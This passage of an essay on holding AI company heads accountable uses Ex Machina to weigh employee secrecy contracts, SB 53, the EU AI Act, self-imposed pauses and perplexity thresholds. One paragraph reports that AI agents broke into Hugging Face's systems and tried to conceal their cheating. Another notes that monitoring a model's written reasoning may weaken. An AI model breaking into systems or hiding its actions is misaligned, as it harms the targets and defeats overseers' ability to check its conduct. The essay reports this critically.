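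Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, though Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares in this way and released former employees from the promise.

Nathan's agreement is stricter about secrecy, because it lets Blue Book inspect all of Caleb's data to see whether he has talked. OpenAI's was probably better at keeping people quiet, because an employee could lose years of pay, whereas Caleb stood to lose a week's holiday. OpenAI's was also harder to justify, because a company can reasonably protect its technical secrets, but an employee's opinion of its chief executive isn't a technical secret.

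The following month, some current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking the companies to stop punishing criticism and to let staff take concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and outside experts (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

California has since given some of them legal protection. Under a state law called SB 53, in force since January 2026, the developers of the largest AI models can't use a contract to stop certain employees from warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger. A danger counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. These employees can also report a company for breaking the law's other rules. However, the protection covers only people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of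 serious incidents, which excludes most of a company's staff.

Caleb would have trouble using it. He tells Ava that he lives on Long Island, in New York, five minutes' walk from the office. He works on a search engine, and it's unclear whether a week of talking to Ava would make him a safety assessor. Nathan's treatment of the androids upsets him most, but it isn't a danger to the public. Nathan's prediction that AI will replace humanity might qualify, since it involves more than 50 people. But Caleb would still have to report it, and his keycard doesn't give him access to the telephone.

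Employees who can afford to leave can speak freely about safety, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on transparency about safety, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Resigning draws attention to a warning, but the person who resigns can no longer see what is happening inside the company.

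### What governments can see and stop

Nuclear plants set a high standard for outside checks on AI companies. In the United States, a power company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a public body, before it can run a reactor. The commission stations inspectors at the plant, can order it to shut down and can fine its owner. The head of the power company can't dismiss the commission.

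The European Commission probably comes closest to being an outside check on the head of an AI company. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model or have experts test it, and order a company to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion.

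That would worry Nathan, but only after he had launched Ava. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and he has never offered Ava to anyone. If he unveiled her in a year, as he seems to plan, European officials would learn about her when the public did.

SB 53 covers more of what a company does internally. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to California's emergency office, normally within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of any assessments they make of the danger posed by models they use internally. The last requirement would be the most awkward for Nathan, because he uses Ava and Kyoko only at home.

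But the state depends on developers to assess themselves honestly, and SB 53 doesn't give it a way to hold back a dangerous model. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, while Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its IPO. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took five times that many, but Nathan could argue that the law doesn't cover his AI because nobody can count the operations in its gel brain.

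The two attorneys general have a different kind of power over OpenAI because they supervise charities. They monitor the company every quarter, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she and her Californian counterpart would sue if they had to. She is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in how OpenAI governs itself. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so here Garland's angry citizens could at least remove the supervisor, though not the chief executive. People who use ChatGPT in the other 48 states or abroad have no vote in those elections. These powers also don't apply to a founder who never set up a charity.

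Private investigators can sometimes see more than officials do. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Information reported in August that an independent investigation had found that hundreds of agents took part and tried to conceal their cheating. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it entirely secret. The investigators could tell the public what had happened, but they couldn't fine OpenAI or force it to change anything.

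Inspectors may also find the next case harder. Researchers currently learn a good deal by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has warned that this method may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. If so, even an inspector with full legal powers would struggle to find out what a system was doing.

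### Pauses the companies chose

AI companies have paused or restricted work they thought was dangerous. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to improve safety and security. The company says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Brockman said OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive and moved the engineers to protecting its systems. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly good at hacking.

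These pauses count in the companies' favour, since a boss as reckless as Nathan wouldn't have ordered them. He doesn't even let an electrician look at the power cuts. But the companies themselves decided when the danger was serious enough to pause, and they can also decide when it has passed. That may satisfy someone who trusts Altman and Amodei to judge this well. Toner's objection still applies, because the arrangement works only while the right people are in charge.

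Altman has warned that a single person or company could end up with too much power, and his answer is competition. He said in the podcast that the world is much better off with several AI companies taking somewhat different approaches. He also suggested that people start rival labs because they trust only themselves to build the technology. He named no one, though the interviewer had just listed Murati, Sutskever, Amodei and Musk.

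Competition limits a chief executive in some ways. Staff who distrust him can work elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did, and customers can switch. Caleb has no such choice, since no one else in the film has built anything like Ava. But rivals can't stop one another from releasing a dangerous system, and each new lab adds another person who may wrongly decide such a system is safe. A chief executive who pauses alone also knows that the other companies may carry on.

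OpenAI therefore wants the labs to follow the same limits. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Altman, Brockman and the company proposed that nobody should take AI past certain thresholds of ability without showing that the safeguards are good enough. They think the most promising basis for those thresholds is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average −ln(*p*) penalty from next-word training. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, its average penalty is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a lab would have to stop and show its safeguards when the figure fell below an agreed level.

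A numerical limit is easier to enforce than a promise to be careful. But a model's perplexity depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so a lab that chose its own test could make its model look less capable than it was. Someone outside the labs would have to set and run the test, and have the power to keep a model from going further. OpenAI has said it will publish its own perplexity figures over time. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future, and it wants every frontier lab to make the same commitment.
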